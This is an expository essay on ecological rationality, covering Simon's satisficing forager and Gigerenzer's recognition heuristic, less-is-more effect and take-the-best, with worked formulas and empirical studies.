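# Ecological rationality as a precedent for ranking decision theories by their results

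## Simon's foraging organism and the idea of fit to an environment

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a way of deciding succeeds because it fits the structure of the environment where someone uses it. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, supplied the idea in the 1950s. From the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed it into an experimental programme. They wrote down decision procedures, which are rules for turning information into a choice or judgement that are exact enough to run, and measured how well each one did. Many were heuristics, rules designed to ignore part of the available information, and some of these beat methods that used more.

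Decision theorists disagree about what makes a choice rational, and they argue mostly from principles and from intuitions about puzzle cases. Ranking their theories the same way, by measured results, would add another kind of evidence. How far the method transfers depends on the role the environment plays in it, which Simon's example illustrates well. An environment here is the set of problems a procedure faces, along with their frequencies, statistical structure and payoffs.

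### The fully informed maximiser

Simon argued against *homo economicus*, the "economic man" of economic theory. The opening summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as an imaginary agent who has complete information about his options, perfectly foresees their consequences, and can solve whatever optimisation problem he must to find the best one.

The mathematics behind the modern version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Take a prospect to be a list of consequences with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Suppose that a person's preferences among prospects meet three conditions:

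- Ordering: the person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are transitive, so that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- The Archimedean condition: for any good, middling and bad prospect, some gamble between the good one and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

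Then the consequences can be assigned numbers, called the person's utilities, such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its consequences, each multiplied by its probability. If utility is money, the even chance above has an expected utility of €5, and a prospect with the same consequences but a two-thirds chance of the loss has an expected utility of zero. The theorem shows that an observer can describe such a person as maximising expected utility. Later writers added the claim that people ought to have preferences of this kind.

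In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon listed what a chooser needs to decide in the classical way. The chooser must specify every possible outcome exactly, attach a payoff to each, and rank all the payoffs, however different in kind. He must also know which outcome follows from each act, or at least how probable each outcome is given the act. (A chooser who only guards against the worst case doesn't need the probabilities but still needs the rest.) Simon's first empirical claim was that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind, but without evidence for that, he thought it reasonable to look for some quite different process.

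Two years later, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for his alternative. It means rational choice by agents with the information and computing power they actually have, in the kinds of environment where they actually live. The best-known form is satisficing, in which the chooser searches through the options and takes the first one that meets an aspiration level, a standard of "good enough" that the chooser has before searching.

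Simon's example was a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One can object that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both satisfy him, yet he would obviously prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Offers can arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he only has to decide whether the current offer meets his price. Simon added that if extra money is worth less and less to the seller, dividing offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a fair approximation to the finer scale. Both replies leave open how the seller should set his price. Simon suggested that this aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are not.

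Simon tried his procedure on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looked only for a line ending in a clearly won position, and dropped a candidate move once the opponent had a good answer to it, needed to examine fewer than 100. Simon noted that this saving depends on facts about chess. If a player could recognise only a tiny fraction of won positions, the procedure would simplify the search very little. So although Simon meant his 1955 paper to be about the chooser, the procedure's success already depended on something outside the chooser.

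### The animal on the branching paths

Simon took up the environment itself in a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), which describes an imaginary animal. The animal's only need is food, and its only activities are exploring, eating and resting. It lives on a bare surface scattered with small heaps of food, each enough for one meal. It can see a short distance, moves at a fixed top speed, and stores enough energy to go for some time between meals. Simon proposed that it should wander at random until it sees a heap, go straight there, eat, and rest for whatever time remains. Miłkowski points out in *Models of Environment* (2016) that Simon saw the similarity between this animal and the simple robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small wheeled machines that steered by light.

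To calculate the animal's chances, Simon turned the surface into a network of branching paths and described it with four quantities:

- p, the share of branch points that hold food;
- b, the number of paths that lead on from each branch point (Simon's own letter was d);
- v, the number of moves ahead that the animal can see;
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

From where it stands the animal sees b points one move away, b² points two moves away, and bᵛ points at the limit of its sight. Each move brings a fresh set of bᵛ points into view at that limit. A single point lacks food with probability 1 − p, so a fresh set contains no food at all with probability (1 − p) to the power bᵛ. Food at the limit of sight is v moves off, and the animal must keep that many moves in reserve to reach it, which leaves H − v moves for searching. It starves if every one of those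 moves turns up nothing. The chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

Q = (1 − p)^((H − v) × bᵛ)

Strictly, food might already be in view at the start, but when food is rare this makes almost no difference.

In Simon's worked example, one branch point in 10,000 has food, and ten paths lead on from each point. The animal can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to find food before it starves. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, so the whole search reveals 100,000. Simon put the chance of starving at about one in 10,000. His formula actually gives about one in 22,000, but the difference does not affect his argument. A blind animal that finds food only by stepping on it would check 100 points in the same time, and would starve in about 99 cases out of 100.

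The table changes one thing at a time. Simon worked out the cases of blind wandering, larger storage and longer sight. The other rows come from applying his formula to changes he did not tabulate.

| Situation | New points seen while searching | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's figures | 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| Blind wandering | 100 | about 99 in 100 |
| 133 moves for searching, not 100 | 133,000 | about 1 in 600,000 |
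| Sight of four moves, not three | 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| Sight of two moves, not three | 10,000 | about 37 in 100 |
| Five paths from each point, not ten | 12,500 | about 29 in 100 |
| One-tenth of the food | 100,000 | about 37 in 100 |

Multiplying the number of points the animal sees by the share that hold food shows that, with Simon's figures, it can expect to see about ten heaps before its time runs out. It needs only one, so even this crude rule is enough. A perfectly informed maximiser that planned the best route across the whole network could do better only in the one case in 22,000 where random wandering fails. If survival until the next meal is what counts, the extra intelligence adds almost nothing, and the maximiser would still have to carry the machinery for it.

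The same rule works badly in the bottom row, where food is a tenth as plentiful and the animal can expect one heap instead of ten. Although its eyes and stomach are unchanged, it starves in more than a third of its searches, and only about one such animal in a hundred would live through ten meals.

Rearranging the food without changing its amount can do the same damage. Simon's formula treats the presence of food at each branch point as independent of its neighbours. If the same number of heaps came in tight patches of ten, patches would be ten times rarer than heaps, and the animal's chance of missing all of them would be roughly the 37 in 100 in the bottom row. The animal would also benefit from staying close to its last meal, which it had no reason to do in the original environment. How well a procedure works therefore depends partly on the pattern of its environment, which an average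 such as p does not capture.

Simon then gave the animal several needs at once, such as food and water. As long as it can store enough of each, it can attend to whichever supply runs low without weighing one need against another. It requires no utility function and no rate of exchange between food and water. He wrote that such organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'" but do not in general optimise.

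These results aren't evidence about any real animal. Simon chose the figures to give an impression of the sizes involved, and he chose ones on which the simple rule does very well. The model does show that, in the right surroundings, an agent with no probabilities, no utilities and very little foresight can do almost as well as a perfect one, and we can say exactly which features of the surroundings are responsible. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model on a grid, points to the same features. Where food is rare, it matters how far the animal can see and whether it moves in a fairly direct line.

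### Two blades

In 1990, Simon used a metaphor for this idea. Human rational behaviour, he wrote, "is shaped by a scissors" whose two blades are the structure of the tasks people face and their own computing ability. Anyone who studies only one of these will fail to understand the behaviour.

Readers have interpreted "bounded rationality" in at least three ways, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) distinguished using Simon's scissors metaphor in *Bounding rationality to the world*. Many economists treat the bounds as costs and still optimise. On their account, someone shopping for a used car keeps looking until the cost of inspecting another car exceeds the benefit, then takes the best one so far. Todd and Gigerenzer object that this shopper needs to know what further search would find, what it would cost and what other opportunities would be missed in the meantime, which can be more than the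 original economic man had to know. Simon also rejected this reading.

Many psychologists instead treat the bounds as mental defects and study bounded rationality by cataloguing errors, such as overconfidence or the neglect of base rates. Todd and Gigerenzer admit that Simon's early writing gives this view some support. They object that these psychologists judge people by the laws of logic and probability, and seldom by how well their thinking fits the environment in which they have to act, and so examine only the mind.

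On their reading, a mind can make good decisions because its simple procedures exploit regularities in its surroundings, so nobody can call a strategy rational or irrational without naming an environment. The wandering of Simon's animal is sensible on one surface but would very likely starve it on a surface with a tenth of the food. Miłkowski, drawing on Simon, qualifies this. An agent's inner workings stay the same from one environment to the next and limit how far it can adapt, so an explanation of its behaviour needs them as much as it needs the surroundings. Simon had remarked in 1955 that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism's skin, since a top running speed or a limit on calculation is as much a fixed condition of the problem as the terrain.

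If "fit" means only success, then it is circular to say that a heuristic succeeded because it fitted its environment. The programme that Todd and Gigerenzer describe has a safeguard against this, at least on paper. Researchers first specify a heuristic as a computer program, with one rule for searching, one for stopping the search and one for deciding. They simulate it to see whether it works, analyse mathematically which structures of information allow it to work, and run experiments to find out whether people use it where those structures are present. The mathematical step is the most important safeguard because it yields conditions that someone can check in a new environment before trying the heuristic there. Simon's formula is a small example, since anyone who knows p, b, v and H for an unfamiliar surface can work out the animal's prospects in advance.

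### Success in the place of consistency

Simon was mostly trying to describe how organisms choose, and Gigerenzer went on to say how they should choose. In *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) argue that, for a large class of problems, psychologists can help settle how people ought to reason, a question philosophers commonly leave to logic, probability theory and reflection. They judge a procedure by its success in the world rather than by its consistency with axioms. Once someone has a goal, such as an accurate prediction or a good return, empirical work is needed to find out which procedure serves that goal best in a given environment, and the result is advice about which procedure to use.

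They limit the claim. A verdict of this kind shows only that a procedure did better than certain rivals, not that it is the best possible. The verdict also doesn't automatically apply to other environments, because "No heuristic or optimization strategy is superior in all worlds." They concede that the usual norms of logic and probability hold unchanged in some domains.

Gigerenzer bases part of the boundary on an idea from Leonard Savage, the statistician who in 1954 gave expected-utility theory its most influential modern foundation. Savage tied his axioms to what he called small worlds, such as a lottery, in which the decision-maker can list every possible state of affairs and every consequence of every act. He gave two examples that fall outside small worlds: chess, where the possibilities are known in principle but are too many to go through, and a picnic, where nobody can list them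 all. Gigerenzer concludes that the axioms have authority in small worlds at most, and that chess and picnics need another standard.

Consistency also does little to guarantee accuracy. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to snow in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance to no snow satisfies the probability axioms. Nathan Berg and colleagues (2016) looked for a connection between coherence and truth among 133 economists deciding whether to have a screening test for prostate cancer. The economists with coherent beliefs did not hold more true beliefs than the others, and the most consistent of them held the most false ones. The study covered only one medical question and one profession, so it cannot establish a general law, but it shows that even people who know the axioms well can hold beliefs that are coherent and false.

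Defenders of the axioms reply, with good reason, that people with incoherent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay €1 for any exchange she prefers. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and she pays each time. She now has A again and is €3 poorer, and the trader can begin another round. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump. Similarly, if people's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money however things turn out.

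Gigerenzer replies that this shows how a loss could happen, and that anyone who appeals to losses should find some. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for them in a 2016 literature search. They found no demonstration of a person becoming a money pump in more than 100 studies of intransitive choice. More than 1,000 articles dealt with preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price each. Four of these articles tested whether the reversals cost people anything, and in those studies the reversals and their costs largely disappeared once people faced arbitrage or got financial feedback.

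The search weakens the claim that incoherence is ruinous in daily life, but it damages the axioms less than it may seem to. Gigerenzer grants that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none, and a literature in which four articles out of a thousand looked for harm could easily have missed it. If people drop their reversals as soon as a trader profits from them, as the finding about feedback suggests, then coherence does seem to matter in environments that contain such traders. A philosopher can also insist that the money pump was meant to illustrate a fault rather than forecast a loss. The fault is that the woman's preferences give her contradictory guidance, whether or not anybody takes advantage of it.

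McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that an animal can sometimes maximise its food intake by choosing intransitively over time, because the options available now carry information about which options will soon appear or disappear. Someone who checked only the pattern of choices would judge the animal irrational. A defender of the axioms can still say that they constrain preferences at a single moment, and that an option which signals plenty tomorrow is not the same option as one which signals famine. This defence preserves transitivity, but it means that an observer has to understand the environment before he can tell whether the animal violated it.

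### A score for decision procedures

If success is the standard, there has to be some way of adding it up. Let d be a decision procedure and e one of the environments in which an agent might have to use it. P(e) is the probability, or the relative frequency, of that environment, and U(d, e) is how well the procedure does there, in money, correct answers, survival or whatever the goal may be. The score of the procedure is

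V(d) = Σₑ P(e) × U(d, e)

A procedure's score is the sum of its results in each environment, weighted by how common that environment is. Simon's animal has only one environment, the surface it forages on, and its goal is to survive until the next meal. The look-and-walk rule scores about 0.99995 there, and blind wandering scores about 0.01.

When there is more than one environment, the ranking can depend on the weight given to each, P(e). Suppose, for illustration, that an animal lives sometimes among scattered heaps of food and sometimes among patches. If it explores, it always reaches its next meal among scattered heaps, and does so 60 per cent of the time among patches. If it stays near its last meal, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time among scattered heaps and 95 per cent among patches. When patches make up a tenth of its world, exploring scores 0.96 and staying scores 0.545. When they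 make up more than about 59 per cent, staying scores higher. Two researchers could therefore agree on all four success rates and still rank the procedures in opposite orders because they disagreed about P(e).

The formula has the same form as the expected utility of a prospect. It is still consistent with Simon's main point, that the animal needs no probabilities or utilities, because only the person comparing the procedures has to compute the sum. But that person takes on some of the work that Simon spared the animal, since they need a list of environments, a weight for each, and a single scale of success.

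The score also depends on the assumption that the environment e, and its probability, stay the same whichever procedure is being tested. The environment can still change when the animal acts, as when it eats a heap of food, because a description of e can include how the world responds to those acts. But the environment cannot respond to the procedure in any other way. Simon had no reason to dwell on this assumption because it is natural in his setting, where the food heaps are arranged the same way whether the animal wanders or plans. The wanderer and the planner therefore face the same surface, and any difference between their scores is due to their procedures.

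Philosophers have two leading candidates for d. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected value. The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they can recommend different acts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose a gene caused both a taste for some food and an illness. Eating the food would be evidence of having the gene but would do no harm. An agent following CDT would ignore that evidence, while an agent following EDT, on a simple reading of the theory, would count it against eating.

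CDT and EDT differ most sharply in cases with a predictor, a part of the environment that forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs according to the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the most famous such case, the predictor has either put a large sum in a box or left the box empty before the agent chooses. Anyone who specifies CDT and EDT precisely enough to run them can put agents of both kinds in front of a predictor and count their winnings. But if the predictor makes its forecast by working out which theory the agent follows, the two agents may face different sums before either has acted. It is then unclear whether their scores compare two procedures in one environment, as V(d) requires, or two procedures in different environments.

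## The recognition heuristic and the less-is-more effect

City populations are convenient for comparing decision procedures because they stay the same whatever method someone uses to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer's group found one of its strangest results by accident while using such questions. For his dissertation, Ulrich Hoffrage needed one easy and one hard set of questions for German students, so he asked about the populations of German cities and of American ones. The students scored slightly higher on the American cities, which ruined the experiment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall in *The recognition heuristic* that the group failed for days to explain this, until Anton Kühberger pointed out that not having heard of a city is itself a clue to its size. The students had heard of too many German cities to use the clue.

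### A rule that uses ignorance

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, turned this clue into a rule called the recognition heuristic. Someone who follows the rule and recognises only one of two objects infers that the recognised one has the higher value on whatever he is judging, and ignores anything else he knows about it. Recognising a name means only having come across it before. If he recognises both objects or neither, the rule doesn't apply, and he has to use other knowledge or guess.

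The rule works only where people are more likely to have come across objects that score high. This holds for cities because newspapers mention large ones more often, and people come to recognise the names they read. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with the number of residents who recognised the city. Recognition correlated 0.60 with population. The figures were similar for American cities, with *Die Zeit* as the newspaper and students in Salzburg as the participants. Recognition followed newspaper coverage more closely than population, so few people knew large cities that got little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund.

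To measure how far someone can trust the rule, take every pair in which he recognises exactly one object. Let R be the number of these pairs in which the recognised object really is the higher, and W the number in which it is not. The recognition validity is

α = R / (R + W)

A validity of 0.5 is no better than chance. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer questioned 20 residents of Berlin on ten topics, the average validity ranged from 0.95 for the populations of the ten largest Indian cities to 0.64 for the areas of the ten largest seas.

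The validity of recognition depends on the question as well as on the names. Rüdiger Pohl, a German psychologist, asked people to compare Swiss cities by population, where α was 0.86, and by distance from the centre of Switzerland, where it was 0.51. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 89 per cent of the answers about population agreed with the recognition heuristic, but only 54 per cent of the answers about distance did. People seem to have largely abandoned the heuristic when judging distance, where it was useless.

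### The formula for expected accuracy

Suppose that a test covers every possible pair from a set of N objects, and that the person taking it recognises n of them. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, of three kinds:

- In n(N − n) pairs the person recognises one object. He follows the heuristic and is right with probability α.
- In (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs he recognises neither. He guesses and is right half the time.
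- In n(n − 1)/2 pairs he recognises both. He uses whatever else he knows and is right with probability β, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the knowledge validity.

Adding up the expected correct answers and dividing by the number of pairs gives his expected accuracy:

f(n) = [α × n(N − n) + ½ × (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 + β × n(n − 1)/2] ÷ [N(N − 1)/2]

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who must take a test on the 100 largest German cities, which make 4,950 pairs. The youngest has never heard of any of them, so she guesses throughout and gets 50 per cent. The eldest has heard of all 100, and when she compares two cities she recognises, she is right 60 per cent of the time (β = 0.6). Since she recognises both cities in every pair, she scores 60 per cent.

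The middle sister has picked up the names of 50 cities at her parents' parties. Her β is also 0.6, and her α is 0.8. In 2,500 pairs she recognises exactly one city, and she gets 2,000 right. In 1,225 pairs she recognises neither and gets about 612 right by guessing. In the other 1,225 she recognises both and gets 735 right. Her total is about 3,347 out of 4,950, or 67.6 per cent.

The middle sister beats her better-informed eldest sister because of the 2,500 pairs to which the recognition heuristic applies. She gets 80 per cent of those pairs right and the eldest gets 60 per cent, so the middle sister leads by 500 correct answers. The eldest makes up only about 122 answers on the pairs where the middle sister guesses.

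The next table applies the formula to other amounts of recognition and knowledge, with N = 100 and α = 0.8 throughout.

| Cities recognised | Accuracy if β = 0.6 | Accuracy if β = 0.7 | Accuracy if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 62.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| 60 | 68.1% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| 75 | 67.0% | 72.6% | 78.2% |
| 90 | 63.5% | 71.6% | 79.7% |
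| 100 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rises and then falls in the first two columns of results, and only rises in the last, where β is no longer less than α. To see why the effect requires α to be greater than β, suppose someone knows every name but one. The unknown city appears in N − 1 pairs, which she answers with accuracy α. Once she learns the last name, she answers those pairs with accuracy β, and her accuracy on all other pairs stays the same. Her overall accuracy therefore changes by 2(β − α)/N, which is a loss whenever α is greater than β.

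The less-is-more effect cannot occur if knowledge validity (β) is at least as high as both recognition validity (α) and one half, the accuracy of guessing. Everyone's score is a weighted average of α, one half and β, so nobody can score higher than β, the score of someone who recognises everything.

This argument assumes that people remember perfectly which names they have met. Katsikopoulos (2010), in *The less-is-more effect*, worked out the more general case, in which people sometimes forget a name or feel that they know one they have never met. The effect then also depends on how often they make these mistakes. In both cases, accuracy falls because people replace a good cue with a worse one. This differs from the less-is-more effects that arise from bias and variance, where a simple model predicts better because it is less sensitive to the sample used to fit it.

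### Cities, football and tennis

The formula describes someone who uses the recognition heuristic whenever she can. To test whether people do this, Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 students at the University of Chicago every pair from the 25 or 30 largest German cities. When students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 per cent of the time on average.

In another experiment, they taught 21 students that German cities with a team in the top football league tend to be larger, and told them that certain well-known cities had no such team. An unfamiliar city might have a team, so this information favoured it over a well-known city without one. The students still chose the city they recognised in 273 of 296 such pairs.

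It is harder to show that ignorance helps. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. All the Germans and about two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. In 2009 a BBC radio programme asked listeners the same question about Detroit and Milwaukee, and 82 per cent in London answered correctly, compared with 65 per cent in New York. Neither result shows much, because recognition may happen to give the right answer for a single pair. The foreigners would have done badly on a pair whose smaller city was more famous.

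A test with many pairs avoids this problem. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 52 Chicago students 100 random pairs from the 22 largest American cities and 100 from the 22 largest German ones. The students averaged 71.1 per cent correct on the American pairs and 71.4 per cent on the German ones, although they recognised only about 12 of the German cities. The 0.3-point gap is too small to show that knowing less helped them.

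The near-tie is more striking because nearly all the students could rank the three largest American cities, and someone who knew only that ranking and guessed the rest would get 63 per cent. But the tests differed in their cities as well as in how much the students knew, and the German pairs may have been easier.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer also tried to produce the effect in the same people as they came to recognise more cities. Sixteen residents of Munich came to the laboratory once a week for four weeks and answered questions about large American cities, so that unfamiliar names gradually became familiar. In the last session, the researchers repeated questions in which each resident had at first recognised only one of the two cities. Accuracy on these questions fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent, and chance alone would produce a fall that large about four times in a hundred.

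This comes closer to showing that added recognition does harm, because the people and the questions stayed the same. But the researchers repeated only questions on which the heuristic had been usable at the start, so familiarity could easily take away an advantage and could hardly provide one. The residents also became familiar with the names without learning anything about the cities, which is not how people usually learn geography. (A correction notice adds that the studies of Goldstein and Gigerenzer overlap with those in an earlier book chapter of theirs, so the two publications are not independent evidence.)

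Sports results are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal asked 50 Turkish and 54 British students to forecast the 32 matches in one round of the FA Cup football competition. The Turkish students knew very little about English football, yet they got 63 per cent right, against 66 per cent for the British. When only one of the two teams was wholly unfamiliar to the Turkish students, they chose the more familiar team in 627 of 662 cases. Because the British students scored higher, Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, counts this study only as evidence that less is as good as more.

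Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings expected recognition to fail in tennis, since players rise and fall quickly and are best known in their own countries. They ranked the men at Wimbledon in 2004 by how many German amateur players had heard of them, and predicted that the better-known man would win each match. The amateurs recognised only about half of the contestants on average. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that these predictions were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 and 68 per cent for two official rankings and 69 per cent for the Wimbledon experts' seedings.

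A lead of three percentage points over 127 matches is only about four matches, though another team found a similar result at Wimbledon in 2005. But the method pooled many people's recognition, so its success doesn't show that someone who has heard of fewer players forecasts better than someone who has heard of more.

Studies that compared individuals have found mixed evidence for the less-is-more effect. Brent Snook and R. M. Cullen asked people which of two ice-hockey players had scored more career points, and those who had heard of more than 100 players did no better than those who had heard of far fewer. When Thorsten Pachur and Guido Biele asked people to forecast matches in the 2004 European football championship, accuracy rose steadily with the number of teams they recognised. The best forecasters had heard of all or almost all of the teams, even though α was on average higher than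 β.

### When knowledge grows with recognition

The formula keeps α and β fixed as n changes, which is a large assumption. The eldest sister has studied hard and heard of twice as many German cities as the middle sister, yet she is no better at comparing two cities they both know. If studying had raised her β from 0.6 to 0.7, she would have scored 70 per cent, more than the middle sister's 67.6 per cent.

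In *Recognition-based inference*, Pachur (2010) looked for such a pattern in ten data sets on subjects including cities, islands, companies and sport. The average α was higher than the average β in all ten, so the formula with fixed validities predicts a less-is-more effect in each, but only some showed signs of one. In nine of the ten, people who recognised more objects also tended to have a higher β. Pachur attributes this to these people usually knowing more about the objects, knowing better cues, or using their cues more effectively.

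He then simulated a learner who came to recognise 100 objects one after another, with α averaging 0.8 and β averaging 0.7, and varied how strongly each validity rose or fell with n. When β rose with n, the effect became smaller and rarer and could disappear, and no change in α with n could fully offset this. When he used the correlations from the ten data sets, the expected effect shrank in all of them. It shrank by more than a third in seven, including the hockey data, where it shrank by more than nine tenths. Once the validities can change with n, an average α above the average β no longer guarantees an effect.

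Pachur points out that less-is-more effects would be hard to detect even if the formula were exactly right, and he does not conclude that they never occur. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.7, the best score in the table is only 2.6 points above the score for full recognition, and a study would need very many participants to detect so small a gap reliably. Failing to see the effect in one of his ten data sets is therefore only weak evidence against it. The evidence that β usually rises with n is more damaging, because it gives a reason to expect a smaller effect.

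Goldstein and Gigerenzer had anticipated part of this criticism in 2002. They wrote a program that learned the names of the 83 German cities in order of how many Chicago students had heard of them, and tested it on every pair of cities after each new name. They did not fix α and β in advance. When the program knew only names, its accuracy still rose and then fell as it learned more.

In other runs it also learned facts about each city it recognised, such as whether the city had a top-league football team. When it recognised both cities in a pair, it compared them by the most reliable fact that separated them. With two facts for each city, it did worse when it recognised all 83 cities than when it recognised 23. Even with nine facts for each, it did slightly worse when it recognised all the cities than at 24 earlier stages.

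So the effect does not require α and β to be constant. But within each run the program had the same number of facts about every city it recognised, so it did not learn more about each one as it came to recognise more of them. Pachur thinks real people who recognise more cities also know more about cities in general. The simulation does not show how much of the effect would remain for a learner who improved in both ways.

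In their 2011 review, Gigerenzer and Goldstein defend the heuristic mainly by saying where it should apply. People must have learned the names in everyday life and must be relying on memory, not on information an experimenter gives them. The recognition validity, α, must be well above chance, and the questions must be a fair sample from a definite set of objects. One critic had asked students to compare real cities with invented ones such as "Heingjing", and Gigerenzer and Goldstein reasonably object that such pairs have no recognition validity.

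These conditions explain away some failures to follow the heuristic, but they do little to weaken Pachur's evidence, because all ten data sets had a high enough α. At most they cast doubt on the one about islands, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein suspect that its questions were not a representative sample. The conditions also count against Gigerenzer and Goldstein's own evidence from the Munich residents, who had learned the new names in a laboratory, outside the domain in which the heuristic is supposed to apply.

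Gigerenzer and Goldstein also report work showing that the effect is larger when people decide in groups and when there are more than two options. Torsten Reimer and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos derived the result for groups mathematically, but they again assumed that α and β do not depend on n, so Pachur's objection applies here too. In an experiment on groups, a member who recognised only one of the two cities could often persuade two others who recognised both and had chosen the other city.

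### Checking the condition in advance

Someone can measure α and β before using the recognition heuristic on new questions. She needs a fair sample of cities with known populations and a list of the ones she recognises. Following Pachur, she should also check whether people who recognise more cities have a higher β. If they don't, and α is greater than β, she can use the formula to calculate how much accuracy she would lose by learning every name. Her prediction could turn out to be wrong, which answers the worry that "fit" is only another word for success.

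Goldstein and Gigerenzer made such predictions for the Chicago students who compared German cities. They used the cities each student recognised, and a β of 0.5, to calculate how the students' average accuracy should change as the test grew from the two largest cities to the thirty largest. They predicted the direction of 26 of the 28 changes correctly. But they calculated α from the same cities used in the test, so this was not an out-of-sample test. The students also chose the recognised city nine times in ten, so their scores were bound to follow the formula fairly closely.

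The formula compares amounts of information rather than decision procedures. All three sisters follow the same procedure, using recognition where they can, then other knowledge, then guesswork. The eldest cannot choose to forget half the names she has learned. To compare procedures, a researcher has to test them with the same pattern of recognition.

Todd and Gigerenzer describe such a comparison for the 83 German cities. When about half the cities were recognised, recognition alone could reach 65 per cent accuracy. Adding nine cues about the recognised cities and combining them by multiple regression, a standard statistical method for weighting cues, raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Most of the gain came from pairs in which both cities were recognised, where the recognition heuristic cannot be used. Regression was more accurate overall, but only slightly more accurate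 on the pairs for which the heuristic was designed.

City sizes are also an easy case because cities do not grow or shrink according to how people compare them. Companies, however, can pay to become better known. Goldstein and Gigerenzer give the example of the clothing firm Benetton, whose advertisements used shocking photographs and conveyed nothing about its clothes. The man behind the campaign reported that it made the brand one of the five best known in the world. If enough firms do this because shoppers favour names they know, recognition will become a worse guide to quality. But firms respond to shoppers in general, so one shopper who changes her procedure has almost no effect on what they do. She would face practically the same market whichever of two procedures she used, so comparing their results would still be fair.

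## Take-the-best against multiple regression

The recognition heuristic does not apply when someone recognises both cities, so she has to compare what she knows about them. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a rule for doing this, take-the-best, and tested it against standard statistical methods on the same 83 German cities. Decision analysts already knew a similar rule and had a low opinion of it. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a well-known textbook on choices with several objectives, found it "naively simple" and expected it to fail most tests of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out that Keeney and Raiffa reported no such test in their textbook.

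### The rule and its rivals

Take-the-best uses cues, pieces of information that help someone judge something unknown. In the German contest, each cue is a yes-or-no fact about a city, such as whether it has a team in the top football league, and a "yes" suggests a larger population. A cue's validity is calculated like recognition validity, but over the pairs in which only one city has the feature. The football cue has a validity of 0.87 because the city with the team is larger in 87 per cent of such pairs.

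To compare two cities that she recognises, a person using take-the-best follows these steps:

1. Look up both cities on the cue with the highest validity.
2. If only one city has the feature, stop and choose that city.
3. If the cue does not separate the cities, go to the cue with the next highest validity and try again.
4. If no cue separates them, guess.

The table gives the nine cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used, with the answers for Dortmund and Düsseldorf.

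| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it separates | Dortmund | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no |
| Once an exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | 30% | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | no | yes |
| One-letter code on number plates | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes |
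| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | yes | no |
| In the former East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no |

Neither city is the national capital, and both have been exposition sites, so the first two cues do not help. The third does, because Dortmund has a top-league team and Düsseldorf does not. The person stops there, having used six of the eighteen cue values, and chooses Dortmund. This is correct, since Dortmund had 599,055 inhabitants and Düsseldorf had 575,794.

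The same cue would mislead her about Essen and Dortmund, because Essen is larger but had no top-league team. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000), in *Ecological rationality and its contents*, accept that simple heuristics are often wrong, but argue that what matters is whether methods using more information and computation are wrong less often.

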